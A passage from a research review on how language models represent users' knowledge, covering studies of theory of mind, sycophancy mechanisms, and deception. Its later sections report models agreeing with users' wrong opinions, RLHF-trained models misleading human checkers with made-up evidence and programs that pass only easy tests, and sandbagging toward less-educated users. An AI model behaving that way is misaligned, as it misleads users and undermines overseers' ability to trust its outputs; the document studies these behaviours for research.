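| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The judgement scores of 15% and 25% are lower than guessing would produce. These models often called Mary unreasonable for buying mouldy chips, which would be fair only if she had known about the mould that the story mentions in its first sentence. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it. GPT-4o, prompted to think step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control.

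The awareness scores also need some caution because the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always said "no" would score 100%. An alteration like Ullman's, with the chips in a clear tub, would show how much of the score depends on attention to what Mary can see.

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness greatly improved its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, while GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%. Prompting the models to think step by step helped less consistently. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, got a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered the awareness question correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the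 size of the gap depends partly on the test.

Lookbacks may explain this. If a model works out a character's belief only when a question requires it, then "will Mary pay for the chips?" may not trigger that computation, and the fact about mould in the text shapes the answer instead. The reminder adds the result of the computation to the text. None of these studies tested this explanation inside the models.

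Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). They had open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move 92% of the time. If it had always played the best reply to its predictions, it would have scored 0.12 points per round below perfect play. It actually scored 0.86 points below, compared with 1 point below for random play. These are 2023 models, and the game is much simpler than explaining p-values, but the result shows that an accurate prediction about someone can have almost no influence on what a model does next.

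Riemer and colleagues also note that a player could learn to answer rock with paper without any explicit model of the opponent.

### Characters who know too much

When models speak for someone, they can also reveal information that person doesn't have. Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models a game character to play and a description of the scene, including what the character could hear and which languages it understood. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said.

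Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. Zhang scored a model by how often its replies included the scene's hidden fact, minus how often they included the twin's. A guess is equally likely to match either fact, so guesses cancel out and the difference measures use of the hidden information.

In eleven open models, each with at most 40 billion parameters, the leak was 67 percentage points for the content of speech in a language the character didn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked them directly, ten of the eleven correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character didn't understand the language, yet the leak in those same scenes was 68 points. In one reply, a model claimed not to understand a word of the conversation and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

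Strong commercial models leaked much less. In the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 10, while all five still reported what the character could legitimately have heard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked up to 36 points at its lowest reasoning setting, but in one condition more reasoning cut its leak from 26 points to 3. So the gap between stating a boundary and keeping to it isn't inherent in language models, and results from smaller open models probably overstate the gap in the best models.

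Whether a model leaked speech the character had not heard sometimes depended on how the prompt was presented. Gemma 4 31B leaked nothing with one version of the prompt, but changing only the layout of the scene description raised its leak to 62 points. Combined changes to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models stayed at or below 1. If a representation of what the character knows governed the replies, they should not be so sensitive to layout.

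Zhang's most reliable remedy was to remove the hidden content from the model's input, leaving only what the character could observe. This cut the average leak from 61 points to zero. Removing the content works for a game, but an assistant needs the knowledge the teacher lacks to explain a p-value to her. It also has to account for her lacking it, so the model has to distinguish its knowledge from hers internally.

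### Recognising a strategy and producing it

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, come closer to a live conversation, since their models talk to a simulated user. They study uncertainty about the user's preferences, not her knowledge. A user might say she likes savoury food, later mention exploring bakeries, and eventually say she has come to enjoy sweet things. People who judged such conversations wanted the assistant to act on a settled preference, but to ask, check or hedge when the preference had become uncertain.

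Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, picked an acceptable reply 85% of the time when two of the four options were acceptable, so guessing would give 50%. When they wrote their own replies, they used an acceptable strategy 83% of the time if the user's preference was settled, but only 37% if it was uncertain and 48% if the user had revised it. They mostly kept acting on the old preference. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models carried it out on 95% of turns, so the difficulty was in choosing one.

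Choosing from a list is easier than writing a reply, because the list suggests that asking is an option. The researchers also looked inside four of the open models. Linear probes identified whether a preference was settled, uncertain or revised 81% of the time (33% by chance) and predicted the strategy of the upcoming reply 70% of the time (20% by chance). The directions for the state of the preference and for the strategy were almost unrelated, and removing or amplifying the first had no significant effect on the strategy. The models therefore encode the state of the user's preference but don't appear to use it to choose a strategy, at least along the direction the researchers tried. A connection elsewhere in the network remains possible.

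Training could partly make up for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48% to 55.5% on average, and adding a reward for internal signs of the strategy people prefer in each situation raised it to 65.5%. Prompting didn't help reliably. Instructions to think about the user's situation mostly made the models more cautious with everyone.

### From a character to the user

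The teacher's case differs from Bob's in ways that matter for the mechanism. The model has to infer what she knows from what she writes, whereas a story states who did what and who could see it. She is the "I" whose messages make up half the conversation, while Bob is one name among others in a text about him. The facts about Bob's bottle are in the story, but the model learned what a null hypothesis is in training. Nobody asks the model whether she knows the term, but her ignorance of it should affect its answer about her catalyst.

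An experiment could address these differences by combining the Module K syllabus with the pair of sentences that swaps the user and her colleague. It would use two invented statistical terms, the Varn test and the Osk ratio, and give the model a reference sheet that defines both so that it can explain them. The user writes, "I've taken Module K, which covers the Varn test. My colleague has taken Module L, which covers the Osk ratio," and asks for help with a result that uses both terms. A good reply defines only the Osk ratio. In a second conversation, the user and her colleague swap modules, and a good reply defines only the Varn test. The user has taken one module in each conversation, so a model that tracked only her overall expertise would have no reason to change which term it defines. She should not give an opinion about the result, because that alone can lead the model to agree with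 her.

If the replies differ as they should, the researcher can apply the patching method of Prakash and colleagues. She would replace the activations at "I" and "my colleague" with those from the other conversation, layer by layer, while holding the activations at the two terms fixed. If the reply then defines the Varn test, the change follows from who knows what. Definitions of any other terms should stay the same. To test whether different evidence of knowledge has the same effect, the researcher could have the user show in a quiz that she understands the Varn test, instead of naming a module. To test for false beliefs, the researcher could have the user describe the Varn test incorrectly. The reply should then correct the description even though the user uses the term.

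The researcher should run each test twice, once with the request for help and once with the direct question "Do I know what the Osk ratio is?" If the same patch changes both replies, the model uses one mechanism both to state what the user knows and to explain things to her. If the patch changes only the answer to the direct question, the model can infer what she knows but doesn't do so when it writes the explanation.

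## Whether sycophancy depends on a representation of the user's belief

When a user states an opinion, it is harder to tell whether a model is adjusting its answer to what she knows, because it may simply be agreeing with her. Suppose the chemistry teacher writes, "p is 0.03, so there's a 3% chance the catalyst does nothing, right?" A model that explains p-values correctly when asked neutrally may say yes, whether or not it represents her false belief.

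Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in 2022. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perez's team found it grew with model size. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to the human ratings that developers train models on, which tend to favour replies that agree with the user. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that critics accused of echoing its users' feelings.

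### Three explanations of agreement

The simplest explanation of sycophancy is that the user's message makes an answer salient. Words that have just appeared in a text are more likely to appear again, so a model is more likely to give a wrong answer that has just been mentioned, no matter who mentioned it.

Another explanation is that the model represents the user as believing the answer. Her belief might then count as evidence that the answer is true, as a colleague's opinion would.

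Another possibility is that the model represents that the user wants agreement. It would still have to register which answer she favours, but her wish would drive the reply, so the model should agree with her whichever side she took.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one thing in the conversation:

| Change | Salient answer | Belief treated as evidence | Wish for agreement |
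|---|---|---|---|
| She describes the wrong answer without using its words | Less agreement | No change | No change |
| An unreliable stranger gives the answer, not her | No change | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| The prompt adds that she is usually right | No change | More agreement | No change |
| She will never see the reply | No change | No change | Less agreement |

### How far a model should defer

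Agreeing with a user is often reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, a model is 90% sure of A, and the user says B. If she is right about such questions 60% of the time, she says B in 60% of the cases where B is true and in 40% of the cases where A is true. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds on A should fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, so it should stay about 86% sure of A:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=6, \qquad \frac{6}{6+1}\approx 0.86$$

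If she is right 95% of the time, the model should end up only about 32% sure of A:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.47, \qquad \frac{0.47}{0.47+1}\approx 0.32$$

The model should switch to B only if she is right more than 90% of the time, which is its own confidence in A.

The calculation assumes that, given which answer is true, the user's opinion is independent of the evidence behind the model's 90%. Suppose the model's 10% doubt comes from a popular web page that says B, and the user got her opinion from the same page. Her opinion then repeats evidence the model has already counted, so the model should stay at 90%.

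A model that gives every user's opinion the same weight will be wrong about one of these two users. To defer reasonably, a model therefore has to estimate the user's reliability, or at least behave in a way that varies with it. The estimate also has to be specific to the question. The teacher may be right 95% of the time about titration, but misreadings of p-values are so common that people who volunteer an interpretation might be right only 20% of the time. In that case the same formula raises the model's confidence in A from 90% to 97%. A single rating of her expertise would give her opinion too much weight on p-values or too little on titration. A low rating can also lead to worse answers, as the next section describes.

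*BASIL* (2025) argues that a prompt meant to provoke sycophancy may contain real evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. Counting how often a model changes its answer therefore doesn't measure sycophancy unless the researcher also knows how much the user's opinion was worth as evidence.

### Seven models and a wrong opinion

Wang and colleagues tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used MMLU, a set of four-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question. They chose the stated answer at random from the three wrong options. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

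Part of that figure may be reasonable deference. Wang and colleagues counted every question, including those a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model with no good answer has little reason to reject the only one suggested. Later studies avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly on its own.

They then had the user claim a level of expertise, with openings like "As a Novice in High-school Statistics, I have just started exploring this topic". They report that agreement varied by no more than 4.4 points within any model, but in their full results Pythia's rose by 7.2 points, from 51.3% for beginners to 58.5% for advanced users. The changes had no common direction across models, and Llama agreed a little less with advanced users than with beginners. Across the seven models, agreement averaged 62.8% for beginners, 60.9% for intermediate users and 62.3%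 for advanced ones.

Changing "I" to "they" had a larger effect. When the prompt attributed the wrong opinion to someone else, described as advanced in the subject, agreement fell by about 14 points on average. The answer was equally prominent in both versions, so the salience explanation doesn't predict the difference.

To find out where the opinion takes effect, they used the logit lens. This method applies a model's final step to the activations at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer there. It gives each of the four options a score $s$ at every layer. To see how strongly a layer favours option $x$, they measured where its score falls between the lowest and the highest of the four:

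$$\frac{s_x-s_{\text{lowest}}}{s_{\text{highest}}-s_{\text{lowest}}}$$

Scores are scaled so that the highest-scoring option gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. In Llama, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead in the run without a user's opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead in the run with one. In the run with an opinion, the right answer never had a strong lead before the user's answer passed it.

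The full next-token probability distributions diverged sharply only in the last layers. Wang and colleagues patched activations there, at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Replacing the activations from an opinion run with those from a plain run cut Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse swap raised the rate at which it chose the user's wrong answer to 47%. The effect in both directions shows that these activations cause the answer. But layer 32 is Llama's last, where the activations are close to a finished answer, so the swap reveals little about how the opinion produced that answer.

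### More than repeating a word

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined earlier layers of the network in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on science and medical questions that each model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but wrongly when the user gave one. For comparison, they wrote a version with no opinion and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changed only because the right answer had moved.

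They patched activations from the plain question into each of the other two versions, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.1, patching restored the original letter in the swapped version only from layer 17 onwards, where the model retrieves its answer. In the opinion version, patching began to restore it at about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases that retrieval.

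A small group of attention heads in these early layers carries the user's opinion. A probe can read the user's answer from these heads much better than it can read the correct answer. Switching off a few of them removed most of Llama's agreement with wrong opinions but barely affected its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread across more heads.

To test whether the heads merely copy a word, Chen and colleagues replaced the named answer with a description. For example, instead of naming hydrogen as her answer, the user said she believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". A program checked that the description shared no content words with the answer. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten when the questions had no lettered options, and when the user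 gave her opinion only after the model had answered. This is strong evidence against simple copying, and it meets part of the fourth test, since several kinds of message involve mostly the same heads.

These results don't show that the heads represent who holds an opinion. In every version the user was the only person with a view, so the heads might register whichever answer somebody in the conversation favours. A control would have the user say, "I think it's hydrogen, but my colleague thinks it's neon," and then swap the two opinions. If the heads still track the user's answer after the swap, they distinguish the user's belief from the colleague's.

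Behavioural evidence suggests that stronger models link answers to the people who back them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions they had answered correctly. In one experiment, a professor backed one wrong answer and the user backed another. The researchers also ran each prompt with the two answers swapped and varied which statement came first, so neither answer was more salient overall. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the answer of the professor, the more trustworthy source, more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model that only repeated an answer from the prompt would not be expected to favour either source.

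Salience still has some effect. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of a prompt to the end, with the wording unchanged, raised agreement in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 points. The move doesn't change the user's belief or wish for agreement, so explanations based on those don't predict the increase.

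### Why claimed expertise seems not to matter

Wang and colleagues conclude that a user's claimed expertise has no effect because models don't encode it. They base this on a plot of the main axes of variation in Llama's layer 32 activations, where the three levels of expertise overlap, while prompts with an opinion and no claim of expertise form a separate cluster. The average activations for the three levels also point in very similar directions (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.997).

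This is weak support for the conclusion. All four kinds of prompt contain an opinion, so the clusters differ in whether the user introduced herself. The reduction to a few axes also discards small differences, which could include a rating of expertise. Some trace of the levels remains, since beginners were furthest from advanced users and intermediate users fell between them. The model also had to reply with a single letter, so the last layer needed to hold little about the user beyond what affected that letter. Wang and colleagues didn't probe the middle layers for expertise or intervene on it.

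Fuentes and Mueller did intervene, and steering along their expertise direction in the middle layers changed the reading level of replies. Both findings can hold. A model could estimate the user's expertise and use the estimate to decide how technically to write, but not to choose between A and B. That would also explain why the estimate had faded by the last layer. Neither study tested this directly by steering along the expertise direction while the user states a wrong opinion and checking whether agreement changes.

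Other work supports the behavioural half of the finding. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,600 factual questions to 14 open models and phrased the user's opinion in 21 ways. Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in another area or not an expert. The user's stated confidence mattered more, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive phrasing. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, the opposite of the trend in 2022, although most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

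A third party's expertise does affect models' answers. In Seo and colleagues' study, "An expert in this area said the answer is X" reduced average accuracy by 0.16, the second-largest drop of any phrasing. Wang and colleagues also found that Llama's agreement rose from 23.9% when the prompt described a third person as a beginner to 35.3% when it described them as an advanced student of the subject. Qwen's rose from 23.5% to 34.1%.

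Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found a steeper effect in medicine. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, they added a hint to each exam question, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a physician. Three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters followed the hint more often as the person's rank rose. The physician's hint reduced Llama's accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly to 15%, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

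The position of the opinion can't fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it after, where it has more influence. But Seo and colleagues also put it after, and the user's own claims of expertise still made no difference. The models may have learned that self-descriptions are poor evidence, since real experts seldom need to ask quiz questions, while writers who cite an expert usually do so because the expert is right.

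Joswin and colleagues also looked for a general signal of authority. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the student's hint from those under the physician's, at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. Adding this difference to the student's run made the model follow the hint much as it followed the physician's. Adding the average difference across questions had no effect. They conclude that the model's representation of authority depends on the content of each question. But at that layer, the difference already includes a shift towards the hinted letter, and these shifts would largely cancel when averaged over questions with different hinted letters. A general estimate of reliability could still exist in earlier layers.

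The strongest evidence for such an estimate comes from prompts that state the source's reliability. In Shapira and colleagues' study, models followed a wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Bayes' rule requires a change in this direction, and how large it should be depends on the number of answer options. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten. Suppose that a question has ten options but only A and B are plausible, the model's odds on A are 9 to 1, and the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options. After the source says B, the model should be 80% sure of A if the source is right 20% of the time, 50% sure if it is right 50% of the time, and 10% sure if it is right 90% of the time.

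So on a ten-option question, even a source that is usually wrong deserves some weight. The right adjustment is smaller than these figures, because the researchers always chose the most tempting wrong option, where a real source's mistakes would concentrate.

### Agreement because the user wants it

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The prompt set up a casual chat between friends in which the user said, for example, that cats are better than dogs, or the reverse. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as tea or coffee, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, which would look sycophantic if only that side were tested, but it mostly rejected the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference.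 On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time.

Agreement on those seven topics fell to 5% when the prompt was neutral and to 2% when it told the model to answer as an expert. A wish for agreement would explain this well, because people expect agreement in a friendly chat. But the prompts also differ in how they present the claim. The casual version contains "I think", the neutral one states the claim without attributing it to anyone, and the expert one attributes it to "a user". The drop could therefore come partly from removing the first-person belief, which also reduced agreement in Wang and colleagues' study. A cleaner comparison would keep "I think" in all three prompts.

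Seo and colleagues' largest effect raises a similar problem. When the user wrote, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", average accuracy under wrong opinions fell by 0.29, to 0.28. The phrasing may appeal to solidarity, but it also changes the question. A model that answers X has correctly reported what "we" think, and Seo and colleagues note that their design can't rule this out. Their social-pressure prompts hardly affected the answers, but one of them was "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", which is a request for accuracy more than for agreement.

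Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy depends on a wish for agreement by changing who would see the answer. In one condition, the user would see it and could respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user would never find out what it said. The models could tell these situations apart, since they used the difference correctly in a separate task where the best choice depended on who received the reply. Yet the user's wrong opinion shifted their answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

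This is good evidence that factual sycophancy in these models doesn't depend on working out, in each conversation, whether agreeing will please the user. It is weaker evidence about habits, because a model whose training rewarded agreement might agree even without an audience. In both conditions, the model was also told that its score depended only on correctness, which may have suppressed any effect of an audience.

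The user's wishes seem to matter more when the question isn't factual. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the people who wrote messages such as posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. They then had models score nine assumptions about each user, such as that she wants emotional support or that she is right, and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models.

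Steering along the probes' directions changed how much a reply validated the user's feelings, but the effects on factual questions were small and inconsistent. One exception relevant to deference was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which became less accurate when steering strengthened the assumption that the user has more information than the model. Overestimating the user's reliability should have this effect, though the effect was small and the direction may also capture features of wording.

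Models may be wrong about what users want. Cheng and colleagues showed people statements that hint at a need for reassurance. When people judged what someone writing to another person was looking for, 94% of their answers were comfort or encouragement, compared with 58% when they imagined sending the same message to an AI system. A model that learned from conversations between people would therefore overestimate how often its users want agreement. In the third test, this would count as a state that is wrong about what the user wants, and the error would explain the reply.

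### One cause or several

If agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and flattering the user all came from one internal state, suppressing one would affect the others. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew. A user might say, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and the reply could agree or disagree, with or without a compliment. The researchers computed a steering direction for each behaviour.

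In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back from layer 30. Praise had its own direction throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, and the rates of the other behaviours by about 1 point. The separation was weaker but still present on harder questions based on popular misconceptions.

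However, the two kinds of agreement need not have different causes. They differ by definition in whether the claim is true, and the model could answer the questions correctly. The later direction might therefore represent only that the response agrees with something false. That would still matter for the fifth test, because it suggests that the model can agree with a claim while its activations encode that the claim is false. It would not show that the model represents the user as holding the false belief.

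Buchan's results at first seem to conflict with this. He steered a model along the difference between its activations for disagreeing and agreeing. This reduced its agreement with both sides of matters of taste, but also reduced its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement were distinguishable, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Depth may account for some of the discrepancy, because he steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement are hardest to separate in early layers. He also built the direction from all kinds of agreement together, which would favour whatever they share.

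A user can also influence a model without offering any answer. Chen and colleagues found that when the user said only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were among those that carry a stated opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The user gives the model no wrong answer to repeat and no particular belief to adopt, so a remedy aimed at the heads that carry opinions would probably not remove this form of sycophancy.

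The opposite risk is that a remedy removes too much. Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that matter most for agreeing with mistaken users in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and phrasings, and general abilities stayed nearly intact. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompt, about a third of the weights matched those from the first search, compared with 70% to 85% between two sycophancy searches that used different examples.

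The commercial models showed a similar trade-off in their behaviour. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct, so Opus's resistance also made it miss useful corrections. It treated users and credible sources almost alike, contrary to the deference calculation. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced their agreement with both users and reliable sources.

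## What honesty requires a model to know about its user

A model does not need to know who will read its answer to avoid stating anything it takes to be false. Avoiding misleading people is harder, because the same true sentence can lead one reader to a false conclusion and not another.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between lying and deceiving. On the most common definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement she believes to be false, and nobody can lie by leaving something out. Joseph Ellin's idea of deception is broader. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as including true statements that mislead and deliberate silence that lets someone reach a false conclusion, and as saying that deception "can be inadvertent". A model that never lied could therefore still deceive the chemistry teacher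 in Ellin's sense without intending to.

### When a simplification is fair

Suppose a model tells the teacher, "If the two catalysts were equally good, a result this strong would turn up about 3% of the time." The sentence leaves out a condition, which is that she set out to test only this catalyst. If she did, the omission does no harm. But suppose she screened twenty new catalysts, ran five pairs with each, and is asking about the one that won every pair. Even if none of the twenty is better than the old catalyst, the chance that at least one of them wins all five pairs is

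$$1-\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20}\approx 0.47$$

The sentence is still true of the winning catalyst taken alone, but she will probably conclude, wrongly, that luck is an unlikely explanation. A statistician who had screened the same twenty could read the same sentence and make the correction herself.

This suggests that a simplification is acceptable if the reader, on learning what it left out, would keep the conclusions she had drawn and the plans she had based on them. The statistician and the teacher who tested one catalyst would keep theirs, but the teacher who tested twenty would not. A simplification that is literally false, such as "a p-value measures how surprised you should be", also needs a word like "roughly", because a model can meet this criterion and still say something it takes to be false.

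Applying the criterion takes little knowledge of the reader. Let $q$ be the chance that leaving out a condition gives her a false conclusion, $h$ the harm that conclusion would do, and $c$ the burden of reading the condition. The model should include the condition when $qh > c$. Suppose a false conclusion would waste a 40-hour week and the clause "assuming you tested only this one" takes five seconds to read. Even if only one reader in a thousand needs the clause, leaving it out wastes an average of 144 seconds per reader, so a model could decide to include it without representing the teacher at all.

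P-values come with many conditions, and a reader who gets all of them may miss the one that matters to her. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Crowdworkers rated the accuracy of statements from 1 to 5 before and after reading a model's response. Most forms of pushback didn't reliably help them recognize that a false statement was false. The forms tested included indirect wording and responses that mixed correction with agreement. A model can therefore say nothing untrue, and even disagree, while the reader keeps her mistake. A model that knew which condition the teacher lacked could put that one first.

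As a different test, Choi and colleagues propose the rule of thumb that a personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Taken literally, the rule fails for explanations, because a teacher fully informed about p-values would not need the simplified account. It works better if "informed" means that the user knows what the model inferred about her, what it left out and why. The teacher with twenty catalysts would then rightly object. The rule also counts against the steered model that denied that direct flights existed to a user it treated as having low status.

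However, a user can endorse an answer that is false. A novelist might knowingly ask for inflated praise to get her through a bad week. The praise is still false, and her editor may read it without having endorsed anything. Endorsement is a good guide to whether a model should act on what it has inferred, such as someone's religion. The conclusions a reader would draw are a better guide to what the answer should say.

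Nobody can consult a fully informed user, so developers tend to measure satisfaction instead. In the follow-up to *ExPerT*, users were almost as satisfied with replies fitted to the expertise the system predicted (3.98 out of 5) as with replies fitted to their own ratings of their expertise (4.01). Seeing the replies side by side helped participants compare them, but the satisfaction scores don't measure whether the replies left anyone with a true belief.

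### Deception without a picture of the victim

Most people would say that a deceiver has to want someone to believe something false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. If an intention is a goal that the deceiver has in mind, then the deceiver must represent the belief it aims to cause in the victim.

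The paper relies on a definition of intention, developed by Ward and colleagues in 2023, that is based only on behaviour. Its example is a game in which a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. The defender's best policy is always to stand firm, even when weak. If the attacker were going to hold back whatever happened, the defender would instead choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The definition therefore counts the defender as standing firm with the intention of stopping the attack.

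The same test applies to sycophancy. If a model agrees with the teacher in order to influence her, it should stop when she will never see the answer. When Shapira and colleagues hid the answer from the user, the models agreed about as much as before, so by this test they were not agreeing to affect what the user thought.

Brian Skyrms, in his 2010 book *Signals*, defines deception without reference to intention. On his account, a signal misinforms if it makes a false state of affairs more probable to the receiver, and it deceives if it does this systematically in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Natural selection favoured the flashes that attracted males, and the females need no idea of what the males believe. Training on reward could likewise lead a language model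 to deceive users without representing what they believe.

### Training that rewards convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually using an automated substitute for the raters. The researchers applied it to two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program.

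| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazy. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the checkers wrote.

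The programming result is the cleanest evidence for the signalling account. No person rated the programs during that training. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, which the researchers chose because people checking code tend to write a few simple tests. The model had no information about any checker and no conversation from which to infer a checker's beliefs. It learned to write programs that pass easy tests, and people who rely on easy tests accepted them.

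It is less obvious what the intention account implies. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained instead on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Changing the reward changed the behaviour, much as fixing the attacker's choice changes the defender's. But the training process made that adjustment, and the finished model's parameters no longer change. If anything here intended to mislead, it was the training process and the model together, a strange sort of agent that has no representation of the people it misled.

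Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. One probe can fail for many reasons, but if reward alone produced their model's errors, there may be no deceptive state for a probe to find.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 essay, argues that a con artist needs a strong model of what the victim already thinks, because the con artist has to stay believable for weeks and one implausible claim can end the trust. This seems right. A program that fools a stranger for ten minutes would also fool anyone else who checks in the usual way, but a lie that must fit everything the teacher has seen in her own laboratory has to take those observations into account.

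A representation of what people believe could also make training more honest. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback. For example, if a student approved a program because her three tests passed, her approval is evidence about those tests but only weak evidence about the rest of the program. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of adapted language models might supply this model of evaluators' beliefs.

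### Worse answers for some users

If training rewards answers that convince people, users who are easier to convince may get worse answers. Perez and colleagues tested for this in 2022. According to *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), the 2022 study used one set of questions about common misconceptions, TruthfulQA, and described users as either very educated or very uneducated. The models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated, which Perez's team called sandbagging. The team didn't report results without a user description, so we can't tell whether the uneducated users got worse answers than usual or the educated users got better ones.

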